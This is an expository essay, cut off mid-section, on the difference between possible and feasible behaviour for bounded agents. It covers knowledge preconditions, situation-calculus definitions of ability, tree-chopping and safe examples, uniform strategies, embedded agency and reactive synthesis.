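# What makes a behaviour feasible, and not merely possible, for a bounded agent in a partly unknown environment

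## What is the difference between a possible behaviour and a feasible one?

A behaviour is possible for an agent if some sequence of actions, or some computer program, would produce it. It is feasible if the agent itself could bring it about, given what it knows, how fast it can compute and what resources it has. For example, opening a safe with a six-digit combination is possible for any passer-by, because anyone can press the six keys that open it. It is not feasible for a passer-by who does not know the combination and has too little time to find it before a guard comes round.

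The difference matters most for bounded agents, which have limited memory and computing power, see only part of their surroundings, and must act while time passes. Robots, computer programs and people are all bounded in this way. Logicians, control engineers, learning theorists, complexity theorists and philosophers have all proposed ways of stating what such an agent can really do. What one author calls "feasible" another may call "achievable", "realizable" or "able", but most of the proposals still share a small vocabulary.

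### Agents, environments and policies

An agent chooses actions and receives observations. The environment is whatever turns those actions into observations, such as a building, a market or a chess opponent. The actions and observations form a history, $h = a_0 o_1 a_1 o_2 \dots$, where each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is an observation.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper about agents that never stop learning, defines the environment and the agent's policy as functions of this history. Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of histories, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions and $\mathcal{O}$ the set of observations. An environment is a function $e: \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O})$, which gives the probability of each possible next observation based on the history so far and the latest action. A policy is a function $\pi: \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$,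 which gives the probability of each possible next action based on the history alone.

It helps to distinguish a policy, which is a rule, from the agent that must carry it out. A policy is a mathematical function, so it takes no time and needs no memory, but an agent needs both to follow it. The paper does not distinguish the two, which is harmless in much of learning theory but here hides the difference between possible and feasible behaviour.

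An agent rarely knows which environment it faces. The environment class, $\mathcal{M}$, is the set of environments that it cannot rule out at the start. Two buildings with the same physics and different floor plans count as two members of the class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the general learning problem as choosing, given $\mathcal{M}$, one policy that earns the most expected reward in whichever member of $\mathcal{M}$ the agent is in.

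### What computability theory and classical planning take for granted

Computability theory gives one exact notion of a possible behaviour, which is that some program eventually produces the right output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) describes a computable problem as one that a computing device can solve in principle. The standard model, the Turing machine, reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape and may take any finite number of steps. A short program can compute a tower of exponents made of four 2s with a 4 on top, although by the encyclopedia's reckoning the answer has more decimal digits than the universe has particles. Mundici and Sieg (1998), in *Computability theory*, point out that the definition sets no limit on time or space. They use "feasibility" for the narrower class of computable functions whose values someone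 can actually determine.

The definition also doesn't require anyone to know which program works. In *The Zombie Misconception of Theoretical Computer Science*, the computer scientist Aaronson recalls a textbook exercise by Michael Sipser. Let $f$ be the function that always outputs 1 if God exists and always outputs 0 if not. This function is computable because one of two trivial programs is correct. Aaronson makes the same point with the Busy Beaver numbers, where BB($n$) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with $n$ states can take on a blank tape before halting. For each $n$, some program prints BB($n$) because the number can simply be written into it, but no single program takes any $n$ as input and prints BB($n$).

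Classical planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that grew out of work on a wheeled robot in the 1960s, starts instead from the question of whether some sequence of actions leads from a known state to the goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) gives the example of a person inside a locked home who has not picked up the keys. Three yes-or-no facts (inside or outside, keys or no keys, locked or open) give eight states. The goal is to be outside with the keys. "Get the keys, unlock the door, leave" is a plan because each action can be carried out when its turn comes and the last one ends in a goal state.

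The *plan existence problem* is to decide whether any such plan exists. A program can always settle it when the number of states is finite, though perhaps not quickly. Aiello and Georgievski give a freight example with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where the action "load" alone has 45 million versions. In its general form the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the problem's description. Aiello and Georgievski add that this worst case may be a poor guide to the problems that come up in practice.

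All of this difficulty lies in searching for the plan. The person in the house faces no uncertainty, because the starting state is known, each action has one outcome, and nothing else changes the world. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) lists "non-observability" among the classical assumptions, while Aiello and Georgievski list full observability. The two assumptions have much the same effect here, because an agent that knows where it starts and what every action does can predict every later state and gains nothing by looking.

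### The treasure and the monster

*Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues, 2000) gives a small example in which the starting state is unknown. A treasure is behind one of two doors and a monster is behind the other, and the agent does not know which is where. The environment class has two members, $e_1$ with the treasure behind door 1 and $e_2$ with the treasure behind door 2. Suppose that meeting the monster ends the attempt.

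| Policy | Treasure behind door 1 | Treasure behind door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Go through door 1 | wins | loses |
| Go through door 2 | loses | wins |
| Toss a fair coin | wins half the time | wins half the time |
| Look through the window, then choose | wins | wins |

Door 1 wins in $e_1$ and door 2 wins in $e_2$. Both are very easy to take, but neither wins in both environments. If the agent randomizes and takes door 1 with probability $p$, it wins with probability $p$ in $e_1$ and $1-p$ in $e_2$, so its chance of winning is at most one half in at least one of them.

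Lespérance and colleagues point out that a plan can be correct even if the agent cannot follow it. For example, the plan "if the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1; otherwise go through door 2" provably gets the treasure, so it is correct by the ordinary standard for computer programs. But the agent cannot tell whether the treasure is behind door 1, so it cannot carry out the plan. "Go through the door that leads to the treasure" and "go through one door or the other so as to end up at the treasure" have the same defect. None of these is a policy in the sense above, because each makes the next action depend on a fact that is missing from the agent's history.

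If one of the doors has a window, the agent can look through it. Looking is a *sensing action*, one that changes what the agent knows and leaves the rest of the world as it was. It adds the missing fact to the history, so the agent can then follow the instruction. One window is enough, since a monster behind this door means a treasure behind the other. Lespérance and colleagues propose a definition of ability that requires the agent to know at every step which action to take next. Under this definition, the agent can reach the treasure if and only if it can sense what is behind a door.

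### The order of the quantifiers

What separates the blind agent from the one with a window is the order of two phrases, "for every environment" and "there is a policy":

$$\forall e \in \mathcal{M}\;\; \exists \pi:\; \pi \text{ succeeds in } e \qquad \text{(possible)}$$

$$\exists \pi\;\; \forall e \in \mathcal{M}:\; \pi \text{ succeeds in } e \qquad \text{(uniform success)}$$

The upper line allows a different policy for each environment, while the lower line requires a single policy, chosen before the environment is known, that succeeds in all of them. Uniform success implies possibility, since the same policy works in each environment, but the example of the doors without a window shows that the converse fails. The Busy Beaver numbers have the same structure, with programs in place of policies and the values of $n$ in place of environments. When the class has only one member, the two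 lines are equivalent, which is why the distinction does not arise in classical planning.

A behaviour can be possible in each environment without being feasible. A policy can depend only on the history, so it must treat two environments alike for as long as they produce the same observations. If they require different actions during that time, no single policy can succeed in both.

Sensing is one way to deal with uncertainty, but sometimes an agent can succeed without it. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) discusses an old example in which an agent has to disarm a bomb by dunking it in a toilet. This fails if the toilet is clogged, and the agent does not know whether it is. Flushing clears any clog, so the agent can disarm the bomb by flushing first and then dunking it, without finding out whether the toilet was clogged. Planners call such a sequence a conformant plan. Palacios and Geffner (2014),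 in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, define it as a single action sequence that is a classical plan from every possible initial state.

The extra "for every" makes planning harder. If the starting state is known, one can check a plan by stepping through it once, but if it is unknown, the plan has to work from every state the agent might be in, and the number of those states can double with each unknown fact. According to *Answer Set Planning*, deciding whether a conformant plan of polynomially bounded length exists is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^P$. This class contains the questions of the form "is there an $x$ such that, for every $y$, some easily checked condition holds?", where $x$ and $y$ are of moderate length. Uniform success has the same order of quantifiers.

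Logicians draw the same distinction in terms of knowledge. In their models, an agent knows a statement if it holds in every situation that the agent cannot rule out, so "knows" works like "for every". *Beyond knowing that* (2016) contrasts $K\exists x$, knowing that some strategy works, with $\exists x K$, there being a strategy that the agent knows to work. The first is traditionally called *de dicto* knowledge and the second *de re*. The agent facing the two closed doors knows that one of them leads to the treasure, but does not know which. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) warns that an agent with only *de dicto* knowledge of a strategy may be unable to carry it out. The *de re* form is still in use. In the logic that *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (2026) treats, knowing how to reach a goal means having one plan that works from every state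 meeting a given precondition.

Feasibility should require only that one policy succeed in every environment, not that it be the *best* in each. Suppose that looking through the window takes a minute, and that time matters. In $e_1$ the best policy is to walk straight through door 1, and in $e_2$ it is to walk straight through door 2. The policy that looks first succeeds in both environments, but takes a minute longer than the best policy for each. Learning theorists therefore often measure a policy's regret, which is its shortfall against the best policy for the true environment, and ask how small one policy can keep it across the whole class.

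### Limits that a good policy does not remove

An agent may be unable to carry out even a policy that succeeds everywhere in the class, for example because it lacks the time. It might have to work out from a long mathematical clue which door is safe, and the doors might lock before it finishes. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* argues that no real program can carry out an ideal policy outside trivial environments, because the next observation usually arrives before the computation ends. Feasibility therefore depends on the machine that does the computing.

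Mistakes that the agent cannot undo are another. If the monster chased visitors back into the hall instead of killing them, the agent would not need a window. It could try door 1 and, if it met the monster there, try door 2. This trial-and-error policy would succeed in both environments.

Feasibility also depends on resources. Looking through the window, finding the plan, or writing it down for someone else to follow may require more than the agent has. Another question is whether the agent would succeed if it tried. A person may know which door to open, have the time and strength to open it, and still freeze with a hand on the handle. Philosophers disagree about whether that person is able to open the door.

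### Agents inside their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a reason to think that no upgrade, such as more memory or a faster processor, would remove all of these limits. It compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game. He is outside the game, sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head the whole game and every other game he might be playing. Emmy is part of the world she acts on, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Such a model would have to include Emmy herself in every detail, and that part alone would be as big as she is.

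Much of the theory of rational action is about agents like Alexei. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, considers every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer can run it. The true environment may be too large for Emmy to entertain as a hypothesis, and so fall outside her environment class. A policy that succeeds in every environment in that class may then fail in the one she inhabits.

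An agent can be smaller than the world and still have correct beliefs about it. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to infer the consequences only very approximately. Such an agent is still bounded, because it lacks computing power.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, prove a precise version of the claim. Their worlds resemble Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid in which each cell's next value depends only on its own present value and those of its eight neighbours. Such a grid can still simulate any algorithm. Their agent is an automaton that occupies a finite patch of such a world. The size of the patch limits the agent's capacity, so some sequences of inputs and outputs are beyond it, and a larger patch raises this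 limit but does not remove it. The theorem does not establish whether any task that people care about exceeds the limit, and the task with the two doors requires the agent to remember only one bit.

Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that an embedded agent has well-defined input and output channels, and the lack of them would undermine the definitions of policy and environment. Lewandowski and colleagues give a condition under which those definitions still hold: the automaton's input cells must contain everything outside it that can affect its interior over some fixed number of steps. The automaton then interacts with the rest of the grid exactly as a policy with memory interacts with a partially observed environment.

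## When does an agent know enough to carry out a plan?

Some definitions of feasibility leave out what the agent knows. Dobrev (2020), in *Language for Description of Worlds*, calls an event A feasible if there is an algorithm, possibly just a single action, such that A will occur when the agent executes it. This makes "A is feasible" stronger than "A may occur", which is true if A happens in some possible future, and weaker than "A will occur", which is true only if A happens in all of them.

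The definition is useful for recording missed opportunities. Dobrev imagines an agent that lives twice and both times walks past a closed pot without opening it. The agent's actions and observations are the same in both lives, but the pot is full of gold coins in one and empty in the other, so finding gold is feasible in only the first.

Feasibility in this sense depends only on the state of the world. Dobrev suggests establishing it by finding an algorithm for each case. If the cases cover every possibility, the event is feasible. A safe with a six-digit combination gives a million cases, and in each of them the algorithm that dials the right six digits opens the safe. Opening it would therefore count as feasible for a passer-by who doesn't know the combination, so Dobrev's "feasible" amounts to "possible".

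Requiring one plan that works in every case doesn't guarantee that the agent can carry it out. The plan "dial the combination of this safe" is correct whatever the combination is, but a passer-by who doesn't know the combination can't execute it. A definition of feasibility therefore has to state what an agent must know to execute a plan.

### Knowledge preconditions

*A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1985) says that before an agent acts on a plan, it has to check whether the physical prerequisites hold and whether it has the information the plan requires. If it lacks some of the information, it must be able to work out how to get it. *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, 1985) gives the example of telephoning Smith. The caller must be physically able to dial and must know Smith's number. A caller who doesn't know the number can plan to look it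 up in a telephone book.

Moore's main thesis is that the knowledge an action requires is knowledge of what action to take. A caller may know that reaching Smith means dialing Smith's number, and know how to dial any number, but still not know what to do, because for all the caller knows the number could be 221-1111, 221-1112, or 221-1113. In the usual logical model of knowledge, "dialing Smith's number" refers to different actions in the situations the caller cannot rule out, so there is no one action $a$ for which the caller knows that dialing Smith's number is $a$.

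In earlier work, Moore needed a separate rule that an agent carrying out a conditional plan must know whether the condition is true. The 1985 theory doesn't need this rule because it treats a complex plan as a description of a sequence of actions. An agent knows enough to carry out the plan if it knows which sequence the plan describes. For example, the plan "if the shop is open, go in; otherwise go home" describes a different action depending on whether the shop is open, so an agent that doesn't know whether the shop is open doesn't know which action the plan describes.

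According to Morgenstern (1987), in *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans*, an agent needs a recipe for each act it performs and must be able to identify the act's parameters, such as the number to dial. It may know an act under some descriptions and not under others. The knowledge required for a complex act derives from the knowledge required for its component acts. This analysis can stop at primitive acts, and every agent has some of these in its repertoire.

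Singh points out that Moore and others studied the knowledge required to execute plans rather than know-how as such. An agent that acts mostly by reaction can have know-how without that knowledge. For example, a cyclist who stays upright by reflex knows how to balance, but may not know the steps of any plan for doing so.

These theories had more trouble with loops. Lespérance and colleagues report that the axioms of Moore and Morgenstern do not rule out that an agent knows how to execute the program "repeat action $a$ forever", although no agent can finish it. They add that Ernest Davis's very similar 1994 account appears to handle such programs properly, but that Davis gave no examples and did not discuss the ability to achieve a goal.

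### The definition of "can"

Lespérance and colleagues wrote their own definition in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing a changing world. A situation is the world as it stands after some sequence of actions, and $do(a, s)$ is the situation that results from doing action $a$ in situation $s$. An agent learns from an ordinary action only that the action happened. After a sensing action, it also learns the result of the sensing, because it can rule out every situation in which that result would have been different.

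The definition starts from an *action selection function*, $\sigma$, which assigns an action to every situation. Unlike a policy, it can depend on facts that the agent has not observed. A situation $s'$ is on the path that $\sigma$ prescribes from $s$ if every action between $s$ and $s'$ is the one that $\sigma$ selects:

$$\mathrm{OnPath}(\sigma, s, s') \;:=\; s \le s' \,\wedge\, \forall a\, \forall s^*\, \big(s < do(a, s^*) \le s' \rightarrow \sigma(s^*) = a\big)$$

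Here $s < s'$ means that some sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, leads from $s$ to $s'$. The agent "can get" to a goal $\varphi$ by following $\sigma$ if the path contains a situation in which the agent knows that $\varphi$ holds, and if at every step before it the agent knows which action comes next:

$$\mathrm{CanGet}(\varphi, \sigma, s) \;:=\; \exists s' \big[\mathrm{OnPath}(\sigma, s, s') \wedge \mathrm{Know}(\varphi, s') \wedge \forall s^* \big(s \le s^* < s' \rightarrow \exists a\, \mathrm{Know}(\sigma(now) = a,\, s^*)\big)\big]$$

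The word *now* stands for whichever situation the agent might be in. Finally, the agent can achieve $\varphi$ if there is an action selection function that it knows will get it there:

$$\mathrm{Can}(\varphi, s) \;:=\; \exists \sigma\; \mathrm{Know}(\mathrm{CanGet}(\varphi, \sigma, now),\, s)$$

Suppose that the passer-by at the safe has the combination on a folded slip of paper and plans to read the slip, then dial the combination. At the start, the passer-by knows that the next action is to read. After reading, every situation the passer-by still considers possible has the same combination, so "dial the combination" is the same action in all of them. The passer-by now knows what to dial, and knew from the start that reading the slip would provide this knowledge. An agent carrying out a plan needs to know each action when its turn comes, but doesn't need to know the whole sequence in advance.

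Each mention of knowledge in the definition rules out something different. Suppose the passer-by no longer has the slip of paper, and the safe allows one attempt and visibly opens if the number is right. The function "dial the combination" now fails the last clause of CanGet, because the passer-by does not know which action it prescribes. The function "dial 000000" passes that clause, and it opens the safe if 000000 is the right number, but it fails the definition of Can because the passer-by does not know that 000000 is right. If $\exists\sigma$ and $\mathrm{Know}$ were in the opposite order, everyone who knew that the safe had some six-digit combination would count as able to open it.

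### Felling a tree

The task of opening the safe with a slip of paper takes two steps, but Lespérance and colleagues also wanted a definition that would work when nobody can tell in advance how many steps a task will take. In their example, an agent wants to cut down a tree that will fall after some finite number of chops. The agent doesn't know the number, and no upper limit follows from what it knows. The environment class therefore contains one tree for every natural number of chops.

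The agent can look at any time to see whether the tree is down. Let $\sigma$ select "chop" if the last action was a look, and "look" otherwise. The agent always knows what $\sigma$ prescribes, because this depends only on its own last action. If the tree needs three chops, the path is look, chop, look, chop, look, chop, look, and after the seventh action the agent knows the tree is down. A tree that needs $n$ chops takes $2n + 1$ actions. Since $n$ is finite in every situation the agent considers possible, it knows at the start that it can reach the goal, and the definition correctly implies that it can fell the tree.

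Now suppose that the agent cannot sense whether the tree is down. It can still chop, but after any number of chops it cannot rule out that the tree needs one more, so it never knows that the tree is down. The definition implies that it cannot achieve the goal. If it knew that ten chops were always enough, and could keep swinging at a fallen trunk without harm, it could succeed by chopping ten times.

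The result without sensing may seem too strict, because an agent that keeps chopping will bring down every tree in the class, so the policy "chop" meets the standard of uniform success. Can is stricter because the agent must also know when it has succeeded. This extra requirement makes sense if the agent has to stop and do something else, or report that the job is done. It is less obviously right for goals that only need to come true at some point, whether or not the agent knows that they have.

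### Two definitions that fail on the tree

It would be simpler to define ability by working backwards from the goal. An agent can achieve a goal if it already knows that the goal holds, or if there is an action after which it knows that it will be able to achieve the goal. Lespérance and colleagues prove that their Can satisfies this equivalence when all actions are possible:

$$\mathrm{Can}(\varphi, s) \;\leftrightarrow\; \mathrm{Know}(\varphi, s) \,\vee\, \exists a\, \mathrm{Know}(\mathrm{Can}(\varphi, do(a, now)),\, s)$$

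The equivalence does not define Can, however, because other properties satisfy it too, including the property that holds in every situation, which would mean that every agent can achieve everything. The usual way to handle such a circular condition is to take its *least fixed point*, the smallest set of situations that satisfies it. To build this set, one starts with the situations in which the agent knows that the goal holds, then repeatedly adds those from which one action is sure to lead into the set, until none remain to be added.

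For the tree, this process stops immediately. The set starts with only the situations in which the agent knows that the tree is down. In any other situation, the agent thinks that the tree may need many more chops, so no single action guarantees that it will know the tree is down. No situation can therefore be added, and the set already satisfies the equivalence without containing the initial situation. The least-fixed-point definition thus wrongly implies that the agent cannot fell the tree, even though it can check at any time whether the tree is down.

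A definition that counts steps goes wrong for the same reason. Lespérance and colleagues call a goal achievable in at most $k$ steps if the agent knows that the goal already holds, or has an action after which it will know that the goal is achievable in at most $k - 1$ more steps. The agent knows that some number of chops will fell the tree, but there is no particular $k$ for which it knows that $k$ chops will be enough. When they wrote, it was an open question whether any natural equation of this kind has Can as its least solution.

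In 2004 Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *On Ability to Autonomously Execute Agent Programs with Sensing*, found the same failure in a definition closer to how programmers build agents. Such an agent keeps a knowledge base of statements about the world and the results of all its sensing so far. It decides what to do by checking what the knowledge base entails, and works out what it might observe by checking which results are consistent with it. On this "entailment and consistency" account, the agent knows how to execute a program if the knowledge base entails that the program may end here. It also knows how if the knowledge base entails what the next action is and the agent knows how to execute the rest after every consistent result of that action. The account defines knowing how as the smallest relation that meets these conditions.

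Sardina and colleagues prove that, on this account, the agent does not know how to execute the program "while the tree is not down, chop and look". The reason is an imaginary run in which the agent chops and looks forever and always finds the tree standing. No tree in the class behaves like this, but after any finite number of looks, another result of "still standing" is consistent with everything so far, because the tree might need one more chop. A check that considers one result at a time therefore never excludes the endless run. In effect, it takes the first result from a tree that needs two chops, the second from a tree that needs three, and so on.

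This limitation is general, since Sardina and colleagues prove that any program that meets the account's conditions could be replaced by a finite branching plan without loops. König's lemma helps to explain why. Each action returns one of two results, so the possible runs form a tree that splits at most two ways at each step. If every branch of such a tree ends, the whole tree is finite and has a longest branch. An agent that met the conditions could therefore have fixed a maximum number of steps before it started.

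Sardina and colleagues repair the old account by keeping the environment fixed for the whole run. One complete model of the world that is compatible with the knowledge base, for example one in which the tree needs seven chops, determines the result of every look. In that model, the run ends after the seventh chop and the look that follows it. The agent knows how to execute the program if the run ends successfully in every such model and the agent can work out what to do at each step from the knowledge base alone. The tree-chopping program passes because every tree falls after some finite number of chops. Sardina and colleagues prove that the new account covers every case the old one did and more, and they argue that it is correct for all deterministic programs, which leave the agent no choices.

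The order of the quantifiers again matters. The agent can fell the tree because, for each tree, some number of steps is enough. The definitions that fail require a single number of steps that is enough for all trees. This difference may not matter much to a programmer who only wants a planner that works. Sardina and colleagues accept that the bounded account may be perfectly fine for implementing deliberation, but they object to it as a definition of what the agent knows how to do.

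### Smart and dumb executors

Whether an agent knows how to follow a set of instructions depends on how much of the thinking they leave to the agent. For example, "Pick a combination, dial it, and end with the safe open" leaves almost all of it. Lespérance and colleagues compare two kinds of executor. A dumb executor chooses arbitrarily wherever the instructions leave a choice, so it knows how to follow them only if every way of choosing works. A smart executor looks ahead, so it knows how to follow them if there is a way of choosing that it knows will work. A smart executor that knows the safe's combination can therefore follow the instructions in the example, but a dumb executor with the same knowledge may dial any number.

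If a program leaves no choices, an agent can execute it smartly exactly when it knows that it can execute it blindly. But an agent can have this blind ability, or "dumb know-how", without knowing that it does. Suppose a program has the agent check a gauge and then wait forever if the reading is bad. If the reading is good, the agent will finish, though it couldn't have known this beforehand. Lespérance and colleagues find dumb know-how useful for delegation, because one agent can make a plan, check that another knows how to execute it blindly, and hand it over to that agent, which only has to trust the planner.

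Planning becomes trivial when the agent executes its plans smartly. Lespérance and colleagues define a universal program for any goal, in which the agent keeps picking an action and doing it until it knows that the goal holds. They prove that an agent can achieve a goal if and only if it knows how to execute this program smartly. The same program is therefore a plan for every achievable goal, and all the difficulty lies in picking the actions.

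The logical model of knowledge overstates what a bounded agent knows. In this model, an agent that knows some statements also knows everything that follows from them, because those consequences are true in every situation the agent cannot rule out. Someone with a complete map of a vast maze therefore counts as knowing the way out, however long it would take to find it on the map. So *Can* describes what an agent's information allows when there is no limit on its reasoning.

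Lin and Levesque (1998), in *What robots can do*, studied the opposite extreme. Their programs are for a robot that does not reason about the state of the world or memorize sensor readings. A program can branch only on the result of the sensing action immediately before, so the robot always knows how to execute it. The tree-chopping program is an example, since the robot looks and, if the tree is still standing, chops and starts again. Lin and Levesque proved that the language is nevertheless universal, meaning that for every *effectively achievable* goal, the language has a program that achieves it. They compare the theorem to the classic result that Turing machines compute exactly the recursive functions.

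The word "effectively" matters because Can may hold even when no program could control the agent's actions. Suppose a display shows a number $n$, and the goal is to press a button exactly BB($n$) times, where BB($n$) is the Busy Beaver number, which no single program can compute for every $n$. Some action selection function prescribes the right number of presses for each $n$. BB($n$) has the same value in every situation, so an agent that has read $n$ counts as knowing what the function prescribes, and Can holds. But no program could control the presses for every $n$, because it would have to compute the Busy Beaver numbers. Lespérance and colleagues would ideally like a method that turns a proof that an agent can achieve a goal into a program for a dumb executor, but no such program exists in a case like this one.

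### When several agents share the work

With more than one agent, it becomes easy to write a plan that nobody can follow. *On the Epistemic Feasibility of Plans in Multiagent Systems Specifications* (Lespérance, 2001) gives an example adapted from Moore. One agent wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination, and a second agent does. A designer specifies that the first agent dials the safe's combination and the second does nothing. This process is physically executable and must end with the safe open, but it is not *epistemically feasible*, Lespérance's term for a plan whose agents know enough to execute it. In a better specification, the second agent tells the first the combination, while the first waits until it knows the combination and then dials it.

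The faulty specification is easy to write because the designer describes the system from outside. This is often convenient, for example when nobody knows the agents' internal programs or when part of the process is a natural event. Lespérance therefore added an operator, Subj, that marks a program as one that a particular agent executes subjectively. The agent can take a step only if it knows that it can, and every test in the program, and every value such as "the combination", must come from what the agent knows. The designer therefore no longer has to list the knowledge preconditions one by one. Under this definition, the first agent cannot open the safe alone because it doesn't know the combination. There are two situations it cannot tell apart, and dialing the combination is a different action in each.

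Subj describes a blind executor, an agent that doesn't look ahead. If a program offers a choice between $a$, which leaves the program stuck, and $b$, which finishes it, a blind executor may choose $a$. For such agents, Lespérance counts a program as feasible only if every possible execution ends successfully. If several blind executors work at once, this must hold however their steps interleave.

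A second operator, Delib, describes an agent that takes a step only if it also knows how to complete the rest of the program. If the second agent, who knows the combination, is given the program "choose a combination, dial it, and check that the safe is open", it may dial a wrong number under Subj, but under Delib it can only start by dialing the right one. Delib requires the agent to be able to finish within some bounded number of actions, so it has the same weakness shown in the tree example. Lespérance kept it because the more general kind of deliberation is hard to implement, and because Delib closely matches the behaviour of IndiGolog, an existing programming language for agents.

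Lespérance gave no general definition for the case where several agents all deliberate. If the first agent plans to ask the second for the combination, it has to predict whether the second will answer, and the second may be deliberating about the first. It also matters whether they are cooperating, competing or indifferent to each other. Even cooperating agents may need to know a good deal about what the others know. To be sure of acting at exactly the same moment, agents need common knowledge that the moment has come, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the others know it, and so on without end. To be sure of acting in a fixed order, they need a more limited form of this nested knowledge.

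### Uniform strategies

Logicians who study games arrived at similar conditions. Formulas in alternating-time temporal logic can state that a group of players has a strategy that guarantees some outcome whatever everyone else does. A strategy can assign any action to any state if the players can see the whole state of the game, but this allows far too much if they cannot. For example, a function that assigns to each state of a locked safe the action of dialing its combination would count as a strategy for every player, including those who don't know the combination.

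The remedy is to allow only *uniform* strategies. Write $q \sim q'$ if the agent cannot tell the states $q$ and $q'$ apart. A strategy $\sigma$ is uniform if

$$q \sim q' \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma(q) = \sigma(q')$$

For an agent with memory, a uniform strategy must choose the same action after histories that look the same to the agent. These strategies are policies in the usual sense. The uniformity requirement also makes it harder to decide whether a suitable strategy exists.

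Uniformity alone does not make an agent able to do something. With the safe that allows one attempt, "dial 000000" is a uniform strategy because the agent does the same thing in every state that looks the same, and so is dialling any other of the million numbers. The agent knows that one of these strategies opens the safe but not which one, so its knowledge is only *de dicto*. Can requires *de re* knowledge of a particular strategy that works, so $\exists\sigma$ stands outside $\mathrm{Know}$ in its definition. Its clause about knowing each next action serves the same purpose as uniformity along the path.

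For a group, it is less clear whose knowledge should count. Suppose one person knows the first three digits of the combination and another knows the last three. Neither knows the whole combination, but they can open the safe if the first person enters their digits and then the second enters theirs. Neither has to act on anything they don't know. In other cases, even knowledge that everyone shares is not enough. Suppose two people in separate rooms each have a red and a blue button, and they win a prize if they press the same color. Both know that they would win if they both pressed red or both pressed blue, but without an earlier agreement or a convention, neither knows which button to press.

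Some logics take knowing how as a basic operator. *Knowing How to Plan* (2021) uses an operator Kh to state goals that are themselves about knowledge. The formula

$$Kh_1(K_2\varphi \wedge \neg K_3 K_2 \varphi)$$

means that agent 1 knows how to bring it about that agent 2 knows $\varphi$ while agent 3 does not know that agent 2 knows it. An agent that wants to pass on a secret without a third party noticing faces exactly this problem. Sensing and telling are then part of the goal as well as a means to it.

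### Defining knowledge by what the agent could do

Under all these definitions, what an agent knows determines which policies it can follow. A proposal from agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, instead defines an agent's knowledge in terms of the set of policies it could implement.

Let $E$ be the set of possible environments and $A$ the set of actions. A policy here is a function from $E$ to $A$, so it chooses one action for each environment, and $P$ is the set of policies that the agent could implement. A fact is a function $\varphi: E \to F$ that sorts environments according to some feature, such as whether the sky is blue. Given one policy $c(f)$ for each value $f$ of the fact, the conditional policy $p_c$ follows whichever of them fits the environment:

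$$p_c(e) = c(\varphi(e))(e)$$

The agent knows the fact if $P$ is closed under this operation, meaning that whenever the agent could implement each of the policies $c(f)$, it could also implement the conditional policy built from them.

Suppose an agent can press a red or a green button. If it cannot see the sky, it can implement "always red" and "always green", but not "red if the sky is blue, green otherwise". The set $P$ of policies it can implement is not closed, so it doesn't know whether the sky is blue. Giving it a window adds the conditional policies to $P$. This fits the earlier definitions well, because an agent cannot implement a conditional exactly when it cannot evaluate the test.

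The approach also describes partial knowledge. Suppose the fact is a number from 1 to 4. An agent that knows only whether the number is odd can act differently for odd and even numbers, but can't make its actions depend on the number in any other way. An agent that learns the number between its first and second actions can combine only policies that agree on the first action. A third agent might have time to work out either whether the number is odd or whether it is greater than 2, but not both. This agent has strictly more options than one that knows only whether the number is odd. Yet it doesn't count as knowing whether the number is odd, because it can't act on that and also, when the number is odd, on whether it is greater than 2. On this definition, an agent can lose knowledge when it gains options, because adding options to a set can destroy the set's closure.

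Other consequences are just as odd. An agent with only one available action knows every fact, since every conditional policy it could build is the same policy. An agent that is part of its environment and has at least two available actions cannot know its own action. If it did, it could implement the policy "do $b$ wherever I do $a$, and $a$ wherever I do anything else", and no consistent environment contains an agent that does this.

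The construction depends on $P$, the set of policies that the agent *could* implement, and its author admits to being confused about this "could". Lespérance and colleagues avoid this problem by writing down axioms for which actions are possible in which situations, and taking the agent's knowledge as given. Neither is available here. Knowledge cannot determine which policies belong in $P$, because knowledge is itself defined in terms of $P$. One suggestion is that an agent could take an action as long as it does not yet know that it won't, which would at least fit the result that it cannot know its own action.

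## What can one strategy guarantee when the environment may react in many ways?

A safe's combination stays the same while someone tries to open it, and a tree needs the same number of chops however the agent fells it. Other environments react to the agent. A chess opponent answers each move, and a colleague at the same workbench may help or get in the way. In such environments, an agent that has seen everything so far may still not know what its next action will lead to, because the outcome also depends on a reaction that hasn't happened yet.

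*Reactive synthesis*, a branch of computer science, treats this situation as a game between an agent and its environment. A designer writes down a goal, and an algorithm looks for a strategy (the field's word for a policy) that achieves it however the environment reacts. The algorithm either constructs such a strategy or reports that none exists. The environment is called a player because a guarantee has to cover every possible reaction, not because the environment is assumed to be hostile.

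### Satisfiable and realizable goals

*Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) uses a version of the game in which the environment controls some yes-or-no variables and the agent controls others. At each step the environment sets its variables, and the agent sees them before setting its own. An agent strategy $\sigma$ chooses the agent's next move based on the environment's moves so far, and an environment strategy $\gamma$ chooses the environment's next move based on the agent's moves so far. Together they produce exactly one infinite history, $\mathrm{Play}(\sigma, \gamma)$.

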